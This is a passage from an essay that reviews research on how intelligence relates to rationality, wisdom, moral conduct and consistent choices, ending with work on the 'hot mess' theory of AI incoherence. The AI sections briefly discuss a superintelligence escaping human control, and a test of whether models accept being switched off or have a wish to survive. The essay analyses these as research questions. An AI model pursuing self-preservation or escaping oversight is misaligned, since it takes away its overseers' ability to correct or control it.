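Burgoyne and colleagues used a test of whether people neglect base rates that had a reliability of 0.46, and an abstract-reasoning test with a reliability of 0.81. With these tests, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.37. Single questions are even less reliable: the seven conjunction problems had a combined reliability of 0.69, which implies about 0.24 for one problem alone. If only one problem were used, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.29 even with a perfect intelligence test.

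Many bias tests have this weakness. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* reports that nearly all studies of the structure of rationality have included some unreliable tests and covered only a small selection of the known biases. *Overemphasized “g”* calls the idea of a separate rationality appealing, but argues that before anyone can accept it, bias tests must meet the standards of intelligence research by being reliable and correlating with one another.

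Together, the two problems would reduce a true population correlation of 0.6 to about 0.28 if the sample came from the upper half of the ability range and the bias test had a reliability of 0.46. That is in the middle of the 0.20 to 0.35 range that Stanovich and West give as typical for tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning. They reply that even after corrections, a link of this size leaves room for large discrepancies between intelligence and rationality, and they are right. But many of their published correlations make the discrepancies look larger than they are.

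The results for myside bias are harder to explain away. Both formulas shrink a correlation, but not to zero, so a true correlation of 0.6 should still have been visible in the data. The formulas don't apply directly to the car experiment, because students didn't receive individual bias scores, and a weak effect of ability could have gone unnoticed there. Still, if ability gave even moderate protection against the bias, the effect should have appeared on at least a few of the 15 issues.

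### The rationality test and its critics

Longer tests reduce the role of luck. In the larger experiment in the 2000 review, single tasks correlated with SAT scores at 0.17 to 0.41, but the total score for all seven tasks correlated at 0.55. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak later built a much longer test, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, which has 20 subtests. They presented it in their 2016 book *The Rationality Quotient*. Makay (2019), in *Book Review*, remarks that decades of research on biases had contributed to two Nobel prizes but had until then produced little success in building such a test.

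The total score on Stanovich's most thorough test of rational thinking correlated at 0.695 with a short test of verbal ability made up of antonyms, a word checklist and analogies. The two scores therefore shared 48 percent of their variation (0.695²), which is a lot for tests meant to measure different things. Part of the overlap may come from education, since vocabulary reflects what people have learned, as does much of what Stanovich and his colleagues count as rational thinking, such as probability and financial literacy. Even so, the strong correlation counts against citing Stanovich to show that intelligence and rationality have little to do with each other.

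Burgoyne and colleagues tried to correct statistically for luck in test scores. They gave 331 people ten tests of cognitive ability and four of rational thinking, and used the correlations between scores to estimate what the tests of each kind had in common. This common element, which psychologists call a latent variable, is in theory free of the measurement error in any one test. The sample was also more varied than most, because it included people from the wider city of Atlanta as well as from Georgia Tech, and about half had never been to college.

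The correlation between general intelligence and rationality was 0.54. A model that treated the two as the same thing fitted the data much worse. Scores on the rationality tests were still correlated with one another after the researchers controlled for general intelligence, though this might be partly because the questions had similar formats.

The result is less clear than it sounds because two of the four rationality tests worked poorly. People who did well on everything else did worse on the test about medical tests and base rates, and the researchers left it out of the analysis. Another test asks people to choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. The average score was 0.74 out of 10, so the test could hardly separate good reasoners from bad ones. The study's measure of rationality is mostly a measure of skill with probabilities.

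Some of the scoring is also debatable. In one problem, participants judge whether a man lives in a farmhouse or a condo. He comes from a group in which far more people live in farmhouses, but he works long hours on Wall Street and wears Armani suits. The official answer is the farmhouse. Burgoyne and colleagues calculate that a sensible person could consider the two answers about equally likely. Stanovich and West had argued in 2000 that when the abler participants keep giving the "wrong" answer, psychologists should reconsider which answer is right. This is good advice, but a researcher who always followed it would keep only the tests that correlate with intelligence.

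The psychologist Timothy Bates denies that rationality is a separate trait from intelligence. *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* (Dolan, 2025) reports that he analyzed 1,570 twins' scores on tests of vocabulary, numerical reasoning and pattern-finding, and on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems like the one about the bat and ball. A single general factor explained performance on all the tests, and adding a separate factor for rationality didn't improve the model. Bates concluded that IQ tests do capture irrationality, which he called "one of the best IQ tests available".

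Other evidence supports Bates about this particular test. In *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, a seven-question version correlated at 0.62 with a 16-question intelligence test, even though the seven-question version's reliability was only 0.70. But the bat-and-ball problem is also a small algebra problem. *A reflection on cognitive reflection* (Erceg, Galić and Ružojčić, 2020) compared the Cognitive Reflection Test with an ordinary numeracy test that contains no tempting wrong answers, and found that largely the same traits explained performance on both. Bates's study therefore shows that a few tricky arithmetic problems measure intelligence well, but not whether intelligent people treat their opponents' arguments fairly or know when to leave a film they have already paid for.

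### Numeracy and open-mindedness

In *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks*, Erceg, Galić and Bubić used a broader set of tasks in two studies to test whether a single rationality factor lay behind several well-known biases. They found a weak one in both studies and concluded that the tasks had "very little in common". This factor correlated most strongly with numeracy and actively open-minded thinking, which is the habit of looking for evidence against one's own view and giving it proper weight.

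This partly supports both sides. Numeracy overlaps with what intelligence tests measure, so that share of the factor supports Bates. Open-mindedness is much closer to Stanovich's reflective mind, and IQ tests don't score it. In *Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences* (2016), Jackson, Kleitman and colleagues gave 250 people seven bias tasks. In their model, people with better reasoning ability did better, but so did those who were less confident in their answers and who needed more certainty before acting on them.

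Such habits may contribute little. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which a measure of thinking habits explained only 3 percent of the differences in rational thinking after the researchers controlled for SAT scores. But they also cite research by Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, who gave adults a broad test of decision making. Scores correlated at 0.61 with abstract reasoning, yet people with low scores had more bad outcomes in life even after the researchers controlled for reasoning ability. So at least some of the skill that intelligence tests didn't measure had practical consequences.

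If bias tasks have little in common, there may be no single correlation between intelligence and rationality. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* lists several studies that found multiple factors of rationality and a few that found only one. *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases* notes that researchers developed the tasks independently and in very different formats. Scores on a test full of probability problems will correlate much more strongly with intelligence than scores on a test full of political arguments.

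### What a correlation means for one person

The practical difference between these correlations is easiest to see in a single case. Take someone with an IQ of 130, which is two standard deviations above the average, and suppose that scores for intelligence and rational thinking follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) both separately and together. If the correlation is *r*, people with this IQ will have rational-thinking scores that average 2*r* standard deviations above the mean, with a spread of √(1 − *r*²). The chance that one of them is below average in rational thinking is

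$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{-2r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given point. With a correlation of 0.3, the average is 0.6 and the spread 0.95, so the chance is about 26 percent. With a correlation of 0.6, the average is 1.2 and the spread 0.8, and the chance falls to about 7 percent.

The table also gives the chance of a serious deficit, meaning a rational-thinking score at least one standard deviation below average. On the IQ scale, that would be a score of 85 or less.

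| Correlation | Where a figure like this comes from | Chance of being below average | Chance of a serious deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Myside bias among students | 50% | 16% |
| 0.3 | A typical single test, according to Stanovich and West | 26% | 5% |
| 0.54 | The latent variables of Burgoyne and colleagues | 10% | 0.7% |
| 0.6 | Illustration | 7% | 0.3% |
| 0.695 | The Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking | 3% | 0.04% |

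The smallest percentages depend heavily on assuming that scores are normally distributed, which real scores never are exactly. But severe dysrationalia, if it means a very high IQ with very poor rational thinking of every kind, is probably rare. Mild cases are common enough that most people will know someone with one.

The journalist Kurt Kleiner wrote in 2009, in a passage on Word Spy, that a person with dysrationalia is almost as likely to be above average in intelligence as below it. This is true for biases that have almost no correlation with intelligence, but not for rational thinking in general. If the correlation between rational thinking and intelligence is 0.6, someone two standard deviations below average in rational thinking has only a 7 percent chance of above-average intelligence.

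Intelligence and rationality therefore dissociate in people in the sense that the link between them is positive but imperfect, and its size depends on the task. If the instructions say to accept the premise that everything smoked is healthy, someone with an IQ of 130 is much more likely than most people to see what follows from it. But they may be no fairer than anyone else when judging whether a dangerous car made in their own country should be banned.

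## Whether more intelligent people are wiser, more moral or more consistent

Bias tests don't show whether more intelligent people judge better when there is no established correct answer or treat one another better, as the optimist hopes, or whether their choices are more consistent, as the pessimist expects. Psychologists and economists have studied all three questions, usually with rougher tests than they use for intelligence.

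### Wise reasoning

Life's problems have no agreed set of correct answers, so wisdom researchers rate how people think about them. Dong, Weststrate and Fournier (2023) describe the main methods in *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research*. The oldest is the Berlin wisdom paradigm, in which people think aloud about a case such as a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away. Trained raters score the answer for knowledge of life, attention to context, tolerance of other values and awareness of uncertainty. Other researchers use questionnaires in which people describe themselves, but people who lack wisdom may still consider themselves wise.

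The psychologist Igor Grossmann measures wisdom by asking participants to read about a conflict between people or groups, for example in a letter to an advice column, and describe how they expect it to unfold and why. Raters look for six habits: considering everyone's point of view, expecting that things may change, imagining several outcomes, recognizing the limits of one's knowledge, looking for a compromise, and looking for a way to end the conflict. Suppose the letter complains that a brother never visits their elderly mother. Someone who wonders what the brother would say, and whether the letter leaves out an old quarrel, scores higher than someone who replies that he is selfish and always will be.

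In *A route to well-being* (2013), Grossmann and colleagues presented such conflicts to a random sample of Americans, 241 people according to the summary in *Wisdom is associated with well-being* (2016). People who reasoned more wisely were more satisfied with life and had better relationships, whereas intelligence did not predict well-being. WHYY's *Does wisdom bring life satisfaction?* adds that the link between wisdom and well-being remained after the researchers controlled for verbal ability and socioeconomic factors. So the wisdom scores measure something that intelligence tests don't. It is less clear that wisdom makes people happy, since contented people may find it easier to see both sides of a quarrel.

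*Social class and wise reasoning about interpersonal conflicts* measured the link between intelligence and wise reasoning in about 200 people. Crystallized ability, which is mostly vocabulary and acquired knowledge, predicted wise reasoning after the researchers controlled for education, gender, the length of the answers and fluid ability (skill at solving new problems). The result is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.27. Education doesn't explain the link, because although more educated people had much higher ability scores, they reasoned slightly less wisely about their conflicts than less educated people of equal ability. Verbal skill might explain some of it, since expressing yourself well raises your score on both tests.

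Other estimates are mostly lower. *How to measure wisdom* compared the Berlin method and three questionnaires with tests of inductive reasoning and vocabulary. The correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.22 for reasoning and from 0.12 to 0.18 for vocabulary. The correlations for Berlin scores, 0.10 with reasoning and 0.13 with vocabulary, could both be due to chance. *How Wisdom Emerges from Intellectual Development* puts the usual figure higher, at about 0.3. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* explains some of the disagreement: tests that focus on the thinking involved in wisdom correlate more strongly with intelligence than tests that focus on values or emotions. In the meta-analysis by Dong and colleagues, the traits that correlated with wisdom on both self-reports and performance tests were well-being and openness to experience, not intelligence.

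This evidence is weak support at best for the optimist, and it concerns judgment more than motivation. Dong and colleagues report that a group of wisdom researchers agreed in 2019 to define wisdom as morally grounded reasoning, but raters can only score what people say. A con man who wanted an elderly mother's savings might still score well by describing her son's feelings perceptively.

### Crime, cooperation and psychopathy

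Criminal records are the largest source of evidence about moral conduct, and they show that people with lower intelligence scores commit more crime on average. Thomas Frisell and colleagues (2012) linked the ability tests that about 700,000 Swedish men took at conscription, around age 18, to later convictions for violent crime. Men with lower scores were more likely to have been convicted, and controlling for measures of childhood social position hardly changed the association (the coefficient went from −0.19 to −0.18).

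Comparing full brothers weakened the link much more, to −0.10. Brothers grow up with the same parents, usually in the same home and neighborhood, and share about half of the genes that vary between people. Nearly half of the link therefore seems to come from things brothers have in common. The rest might come from intelligence, or from something else that differs between brothers, such as how well they did at school and what jobs they got afterward.

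Intelligent criminals might also be better at avoiding arrest. Terrie Moffitt and Phil Silva (1988) tested this by asking a group of New Zealand teenagers what offenses they had committed. Those who admitted to many offenses but had no police record scored about as low on IQ tests as those the police had caught, so differences in who gets caught don't seem to explain the link between low intelligence and crime.

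None of this shows that intelligent people see more clearly that crime is wrong. Someone may decide not to steal a car because he foresees a prison sentence, or because a good salary gives him more to lose. He might have no feeling for the car's owner, and might steal it if he were certain to get away with it.

Experiments can separate prudence from kindness, because the researchers control what each choice pays. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or cheat. Suppose they get £4 each if both cooperate and £2 each if both cheat, while a player who cheats a cooperator gets £7 and leaves the other with nothing. In a single round, cheating pays more whatever the other player does. But if each round has a 75 percent chance of being followed by another, the game lasts four rounds on average. Two players who keep cooperating can then expect £16 each. A player who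 cheats from the start, and whose partner cheats in every later round, can expect £7 plus three rounds at £2, or £13. If the chance of another round is only 50 percent, the game lasts two rounds on average, and the cheater can expect £9, compared with £8 for cooperating.

The economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) sorted people into groups with higher and lower scores on an abstract-reasoning test and had each group play repeated games of this kind. Both groups cooperated about equally often at first. With practice, the higher-scoring groups came close to full cooperation, while cooperation in the lower-scoring groups declined. The effect was large, but only in games where a player had to give up a gain now to avoid a bigger loss later. In an earlier version of the research, the groups no longer differed when the researchers made another round less likely. Agreeable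 people cooperated more at first, but that difference soon faded. The more intelligent players seem to have understood better when cooperation was in their interest, which is instrumental rationality rather than moral motivation.

People with psychopathic traits are a more direct test, because they tend to lack guilt and concern for others. A 2019 meta-analysis by Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy, so intelligence does almost nothing to predict who lacks a conscience. People with psychopathic traits are very slightly less intelligent than average, although films often portray them as geniuses. If −0.07 is right and the traits roughly follow a bell curve, someone with an IQ of 130 has about a 44 percent chance of being more psychopathic than the average person. Intelligence predicts lawbreaking a little better. The correlation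 was −0.13 for antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis that depends more on a history of breaking rules and laws.

### The argument over extrapolating to machines

Participants in online discussions of the orthogonality thesis disagree about whether such correlations matter for AI. One participant complained that the thesis is trivial if it means only that intelligence and good values are not perfectly correlated. Most people reject the stronger version, which says we can't count on a superintelligence having decent values. This participant thought they had a reason to reject it, because more intelligent people commit fewer crimes and less violence, and argued that anyone who believes the strong thesis about machines should explain why it appears to fail in humans.

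Another participant replied that large rockets blow up less often than small ones, but nobody would build a rocket a hundred times bigger than any before it and trust it to be safe because of its size. The first participant answered that large rockets are safer because they cost more to lose, so engineers test them more. Nobody tests clever brains more thoroughly than dull ones, they argued, so the correlation in humans needs some other explanation.

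Evidence on crime and cooperation suggests some reasons why intelligent people behave well. They are better at foreseeing punishment, often have more to lose, and are better at maintaining relationships that benefit them in the long run. These reasons depend on a person's circumstances. People can go to prison and need others for nearly everything, whereas a superintelligence that had escaped human control might face no punishment and need nobody's cooperation. In that case, foresight would give it no such reason to hold back.

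Some of the correlation may come from moral insight, since nobody has shown that prudence and circumstances account for all of it. But that part would be small, and the evidence comes only from humans, nearly all of whom start out with some sympathy for others. The correlation does count against the idea that intelligence makes people morally worse.

### Consistent choices

Economists can test whether somebody's choices are coherent from any record of what they bought. Suppose that on Monday apples cost £1 and pears cost £2, and Ana spends £10 on 2 apples and 4 pears. She could have had 4 apples and 2 pears for £8, so she seems to prefer the basket she bought. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she spends £10 on 4 apples and 2 pears even though Monday's basket would now cost only £8, so she seems to prefer the other basket. If she likes having more fruit, no single utility function can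 explain both choices.

The full test, which economists call the generalized axiom of revealed preference, looks for contradictions of this kind through chains of any length. If a person's choices contain none, some utility function describes them all. If they do contain some, economists measure how bad the contradictions are with a score *e* between 0 and 1. They count a rejected basket as affordable only if it cost less than a fraction *e* of what the person spent, and find the largest *e* at which the contradictions disappear. For Ana, that is

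$$e = \frac{8}{10} = 0.8$$

which means that she could be wasting up to 20 percent of her budget. A trader who bought each basket on the day it cost £8 and sold it to her on the day she paid £10 would make £4 out of her £20.

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave this test to 1,182 Dutch adults from a nationally representative panel. Each person made 25 choices online about how to divide points between two accounts, one of which would pay out at random. The price of points differed between the accounts and changed with each choice. The average score was 0.881, so people wasted up to 12 percent of their budgets on average. People with high incomes scored 3.3 percentage points higher than those with low incomes, and the most educated scored 2.6 percentage points higher than the least educated.

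Of the participants, 467 had also taken the three-question Cognitive Reflection Test, which includes the bat-and-ball problem. Their scores on the two tests correlated at 0.193. Because the reflection test is so short, luck must have lowered this figure. If both tests had a reliability of 0.6, for instance, the true correlation would be about 0.32. But part of the correlation may come from schooling, since people who have studied mathematics are probably more comfortable with the graphs participants used to make their choices.

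A high score also doesn't mean that someone chose well. Someone who put every point in the same account every time would score a perfect 1, even though they would often be buying the expensive points when the cheaper ones were just as likely to pay out. When the researchers also counted such mistakes, the average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

The pessimist's claim is more demanding because it concerns expected utility, not just any utility function. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021) reanalyzed the Dutch experiment and two similar American ones. Only 5 of the 3,724 participants made choices that exactly fitted expected utility for someone who dislikes risk. People who got at least two of the three reflection questions right came closer than the rest, but the difference is equivalent to a correlation of only about 0.1. Most of the participants who didn't fit exactly might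 still have been trying to maximize expected utility and making mistakes. After allowing for a plausible degree of misreading prices, the analysis could rule out expected utility for at most 30 percent of the Dutch participants and at most 11 and 21 percent of those in the American experiments.

Later tests found equally weak links with intelligence. In an exploratory analysis, *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) found a correlation of 0.12 between the consistency of people's choices and their scores on a 16-question test of cognitive ability.

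In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether people who are consistent in an experiment are also consistent in the supermarket. They took two years of purchase records for 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain and applied the test to each customer's monthly spending on meat and vegetables. The same customers then made 22 choices between risky accounts, much like those in the Dutch experiment. The average scores were nearly equal, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but individual customers' scores in the two settings were uncorrelated.

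The customers also answered seven abstract-reasoning questions. With income, education and personality held constant, the number of right answers did not predict consistency in either setting, only how well people avoided blunders such as buying the more expensive points. But customers who shopped more often were more consistent in the supermarket. Ten more shopping days a month was associated with a consistency score about 0.024 higher.

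Supermarket records may hide some real correlation, because Chen and colleagues found that customers' tastes shifted toward vegetables in spring, and a change of taste can look like inconsistency. But customers' consistency in buying one kind of food also barely predicted their consistency in buying another, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.17 for different pairs of foods. In a further experiment with 302 customers, where everyone saw the same prices, consistency in decisions about risk, sharing money and buying food correlated at 0.25 to 0.41. Consistency looks more like a set of habits that people pick up where they get practice than a single trait that comes with intelligence, which should have made all these correlations higher.

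### What inconsistency costs

The argument for the pessimistic inference assumes that inconsistency harms an agent, so a capable agent would get rid of it. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig looked for evidence of this harm. None of the 107 articles they found on money pumps and circular preferences described a real person who had been repeatedly exploited in this way. They then asked roughly 1,000 decision researchers for examples of inconsistency making people poorer, sicker or less accurate. The researchers suggested ten studies, only one of which was worth a closer look. Its participants placed hypothetical bets that broke the laws of probability.

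The best evidence found concerns preference reversals. For example, a person is offered two lottery tickets and chooses A, which has a high chance of a small prize, over B, which has a low chance of a big one. But she says she would sell A for $3 and B for $5. A trader can sell her B for $5, swap it for A, which she prefers, and buy A back for $3, leaving her with no ticket and $2 less than she started with.

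Of 1,036 articles on such reversals, only four tested whether they cost people anything. In all four, people who lost money through reversals soon made fewer of them or lost less by them. In one experiment, reversals fell from a third of choices to less than 5 percent after nine rounds of trading. In another, the number of reversals fell from 55 to 1 after three trades.

Arkes and colleagues take this as evidence that incoherence isn't worth worrying about. It is also what we would expect from Yudkowsky's story of the taxi passenger, since losing money was enough to make people correct themselves. Both readings can be right. People become more consistent when someone exploits their inconsistencies for money, but that rarely happens in ordinary life, so most inconsistencies survive.

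Some inconsistencies may not be mistakes. Arkes and colleagues describe a dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the bowl out of politeness, but would have taken one if there had been two. Adding a second apple seems to reverse his preference between an apple and nothing. Like the traveler who pays to fly to Paris and home again, he looks inconsistent only if we ignore what he cares about, which in his case includes being polite.

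Consistency doesn't guarantee true beliefs. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, nearly all economists, about PSA testing, which screens men for prostate cancer. They checked whether each person's probability estimates were consistent with one another and whether they matched the medical evidence. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. In another study of more than 800 people, those who violated expected utility theory and were inconsistent over time earned more on average than those who didn't.

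The strongest evidence on the other side comes from the Dutch experiment. Among 517 households, a consistency score one standard deviation higher for the person who managed the finances was associated with about 18 percent more wealth. The link hardly changed when Choi and colleagues controlled for income, education, occupation, attitudes to risk and conscientiousness. It shrank only somewhat when they added the reflection test, so consistency was not just a proxy for intelligence. But this doesn't show that inconsistency itself lost anyone money, because careful people may both save more and concentrate harder on a dull experiment.

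Arkes and colleagues point out that hardly any researchers have looked for harm from inconsistency, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that there is none. People are also hard to exploit with a money pump, because they notice when their money has run out and stop trading.

### How strongly intelligence predicts each trait

The last column of the table uses the same calculation as in the previous section, again for a person with an IQ of 130.

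| Trait | Correlation with intelligence | Chance of being worse than average at an IQ of 130 |
|---|---|---|
| Rational thinking, corrected for luck in the tests (Burgoyne and colleagues) | 0.54 | 10% |
| Wise reasoning (most estimates) | 0.1 to 0.3 | 26% to 42% |
| Consistent choices in experiments (Choi and colleagues; *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis*) | 0.12 to 0.19 | 35% to 40% |
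| Freedom from psychopathic traits (Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues) | 0.07 | 44% |
| Consistent choices in the supermarket (Chen and colleagues) | About 0 | About 50% |

Violent crime and cooperation aren't in the table because the studies report them in other units. The link between intelligence and violent crime is clear but shrinks by nearly half when researchers compare brothers. The link between intelligence and cooperation is strong in long games that reward patience but may disappear in shorter ones.

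Only the figure for rational thinking is corrected for unreliable tests, so the others are probably too low. Even if the true correlation for wisdom or consistency were 0.4, about one in five people with an IQ of 130 would still be less wise or less consistent than average.

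## The claim that more intelligent systems are less coherent

In people, the link between intelligence and consistent choices is weak, but when researchers find one, it is usually positive. By contrast, the "hot mess theory" that Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023 holds that gains in intelligence usually come with a loss of coherence. If that held for machines, AIs would become less like the single-minded maximizers that pessimists expect as they became more intelligent.

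Besides human inconsistency, he pointed to language models. When one does something unexpected, it has usually done something ill-conceived that it might not have done if the user had worded the request differently or the software had drawn different random numbers. It is almost never following a clear goal of its own in place of its instructions. He also argued that acting only to maximize one utility function is a very strict constraint, which a complicated system is more likely to break than a simple one.

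Sohl-Dickstein argues that training a model against an objective does not ensure coherence, because people then use the model for tasks unlike the ones it trained on. In reinforcement learning, there is usually no fixed objective even during training, partly because engineers often train several models together and each changes what the others learn from.

### The survey of 2023

There was no accepted way to measure coherence, so Sohl-Dickstein asked people to judge it. He recruited 14 acquaintances who had PhDs or were working toward them, all with research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He asked those six to consider how well a single fixed utility function would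 explain each entity's behavior, how well that behavior fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being a "hot mess". He didn't tell anyone his hypothesis, and nobody ranked the entries on both traits.

One group judged the intelligence of living creatures, institutions and machine-learning models, and another judged their coherence. In all three categories, the entries judged more intelligent tended to be judged less coherent. The judges largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, which suggests that they understood the question about coherence in different ways.

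Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot experiment and listed several ways it could mislead. A crow might be just as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less coherent because we understand less of its behavior. The trend might also reverse at some level of intelligence, if very intelligent systems examined their own behavior and made it more consistent. He suggested that researchers treat such a reversal as a warning sign.

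In the forum discussion *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one participant raises two further problems. The participant imagines an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree won't pull the lever when it is dry, so it isn't much of a maximizer, but it seems coherent because its behavior is so easy to describe. The participant also suspects that the list of institutions was biased, because clever or single-minded institutions come to mind more easily. Suppose 100 institutions are divided equally among the four combinations of these traits, and the 25 with neither trait are left off the list. Half of the clever institutions on the list will be single-minded, compared with all of the others. The list will then show a negative correlation that doesn't exist among all 100.

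Sohl-Dickstein also acknowledged that an entity could become less coherent and still get more done. He estimated its effectiveness as roughly its capability multiplied by the fraction of that capability it applies coherently. A system with a capability of 10 that applies 90 percent of it coherently has an effectiveness of 9, while one with a capability of 100 that applies only half of it coherently has an effectiveness of 50, so it could be more dangerous. Another participant in the discussion points out that AI companies select for effectiveness in this sense, since customers have little use for a highly capable system that keeps undermining its own work.

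### Systematic and random error

A footnote to the 2023 essay suggested a more objective test, checking whether an AI's failures repeat or vary. Hägele, Sohl-Dickstein and three colleagues ran this test in their 2026 paper. They measured error-incoherence, defined in the first section as the share of a model's error that varies from run to run (the variance) instead of repeating (bias²).

Suppose the right answer to a question is 0, and we measure error as the average squared distance from 0. None of the three models in the table is reliably right.

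| The model's answers | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| +1 or −1 at random, equally often | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 or 2 at random, equally often | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The first two models are equally inaccurate, but the first makes the same mistake every time, while the second's errors have no consistent direction.

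The measure has a simple meaning when a task is pass or fail. In the coding experiments, a program's unit tests (small automatic checks) decide whether it works. If a model fails a particular test in a share *p* of its runs, then

$$\text{bias}^2 = p^2, \qquad \text{variance} = p(1-p), \qquad \text{error} = p$$

and its error-incoherence on that test is 1 − *p*. Over a whole set of tests, error-incoherence is roughly the chance that a test the model has just failed would pass if the model started the task again from scratch. A model that fails the same tests every time scores 0.

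For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions to calculate how far a model's probabilities for the options were from the right answer. Two other ways of splitting the error gave similar results. The researchers asked the leading models for a probability for each option, not a single letter, so that a model could express doubt instead of guessing.

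The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 family, which let the researchers compare models of different sizes. All were current in the summer of 2025 and are now well behind the best systems. They answered difficult science questions from the GPQA test and general-knowledge questions from the MMLU test, and three of the models also fixed bugs in real software. Other questions concerned safety, such as whether the model would accept being switched off. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they showed the model ten different sets of sample questions and took three answers with each.

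They also trained small models from scratch to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that searches step by step for the best value of something. The task was like walking to the lowest point of a long, narrow valley, but in four dimensions, with some directions curving 50 times more sharply than others. An ordinary program generated 20,000 runs of 4,096 steps each. The models, which had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, learned to predict each step from the current position, written out as digits. The researchers then started the models at new points and had them generate every step themselves. Because the correct endpoint was known exactly, the researchers could measure whether the models missed it in a consistent direction or scattered around it.

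### Longer reasoning and larger models

The clearest result from Hägele and colleagues is that error-incoherence was higher on questions where a model wrote more, on average, before answering. This pattern appeared in every setting. On the coding tasks, error-incoherence rose with the number of actions the model took, and in the toy optimizer it rose with the number of steps. There were a few exceptions among the open-ended safety questions, and the charts for the multiple-choice ones leave out sets with no noticeable trend.

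The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 a safety question about being disconnected, and the model switched between the two possible answers almost every time. They picked this question because its variance was among the highest in the set, so it isn't typical, but it shows what they mean by a "hot mess". A model with a settled wish to survive, and no reason to hide it, would presumably have given the same answer every time.

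The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions their error-incoherence also fell, so the remaining mistakes were more often the same ones. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, although Hägele and colleagues describe the rise as noisy. They found much the same with Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3, except that Llama 3 showed no rise on the hardest general-knowledge questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than model size did.

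Larger models can have higher error-incoherence without being more erratic. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 0.4 and a variance of 0.2 on some hard questions, while a large one has 0.1 for each. The large model has half the variance, but its error-incoherence is higher (0.1/0.2 = 0.5, compared with 0.2/0.6 = 0.33) because its bias² is only a quarter as large. This is roughly what happened with Qwen3, where bias fell with size at a similar rate for all questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones.

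The toy optimizer showed the same pattern more strongly. As the models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that a model learns the right objective sooner than it learns to pursue it reliably. The variance here differs somewhat from that in the other experiments. The small models always chose their most likely next digit, so two runs from the same starting point would be identical, and the variance came from using different starting points.

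Hägele and colleagues did not test why longer reasoning goes with more varied errors, but they suggest that random slips accumulate unless something corrects them. This can't be the whole explanation. Suppose each step adds a random error with variance *v* and a systematic error *b*. After *n* steps, the variance is *nv* and the bias² is *n*²*b*², so

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{nv}{nv + n^2b^2} = \frac{v}{v + nb^2}$$

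which falls as *n* grows. For accumulation to produce the opposite trend, the systematic errors have to be very small, or partly cancel out along the way.

*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) gives further evidence that random slips accumulate. Successful runs of a task tended to use tools in a characteristic way, whichever model was doing it. Models that were able to do the task sometimes failed because they drifted from this way of working by chance, a little at a time, and this held in all 11 model families tested. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* proposes a more specific cause, that a model loses track of something it read much earlier. The factory AI might read on its first page that the night shift must stay quiet, then write thousands of lines of scheduling and run the loudest press at 3 a.m. Repeating the rule just before the decision would test this explanation,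 because a model that had only lost track of the rule would then obey it.

Averaging several answers can partly fix incoherence. When Hägele and colleagues did this with o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. If bias² and variance both start at 1, averaging ten answers cuts the variance to 0.1 and the error-incoherence from 0.5 to about 0.09. This works for exam questions, but an AI running a factory usually can't take a physical action ten times and average the results.

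### Whether difficulty explains the result

Models usually reason longer about harder questions, so the result might have more to do with difficulty than with reasoning. One commenter on the critical essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* considered the result trivial, arguing that models make more mistakes on complex tasks and that mistakes are variance. But a mistake that a model makes every time counts as bias, so errors would not necessarily vary more on hard questions. In the pass-or-fail case, making a single test harder lowers its error-incoherence, from 0.9 when a model fails it in 10 percent of runs to 0.1 when the model fails it in 90 percent.

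Hägele and colleagues acknowledge the problem of difficulty and tried to address it by comparing answers to the same question, separating those with longer-than-usual reasoning from those with shorter-than-usual reasoning. The two groups were about equally accurate, but those with longer reasoning had much higher error-incoherence. They found the same result on the coding tasks when they divided the runs by number of actions.

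This rules out the simplest version of the objection, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the inconsistency. Some questions may have only one answer that a short argument can support but several that a long argument can, so long answers would vary more whichever model wrote them. A model might also write more when it is uncertain, so its uncertainty would cause both the length and the variation.

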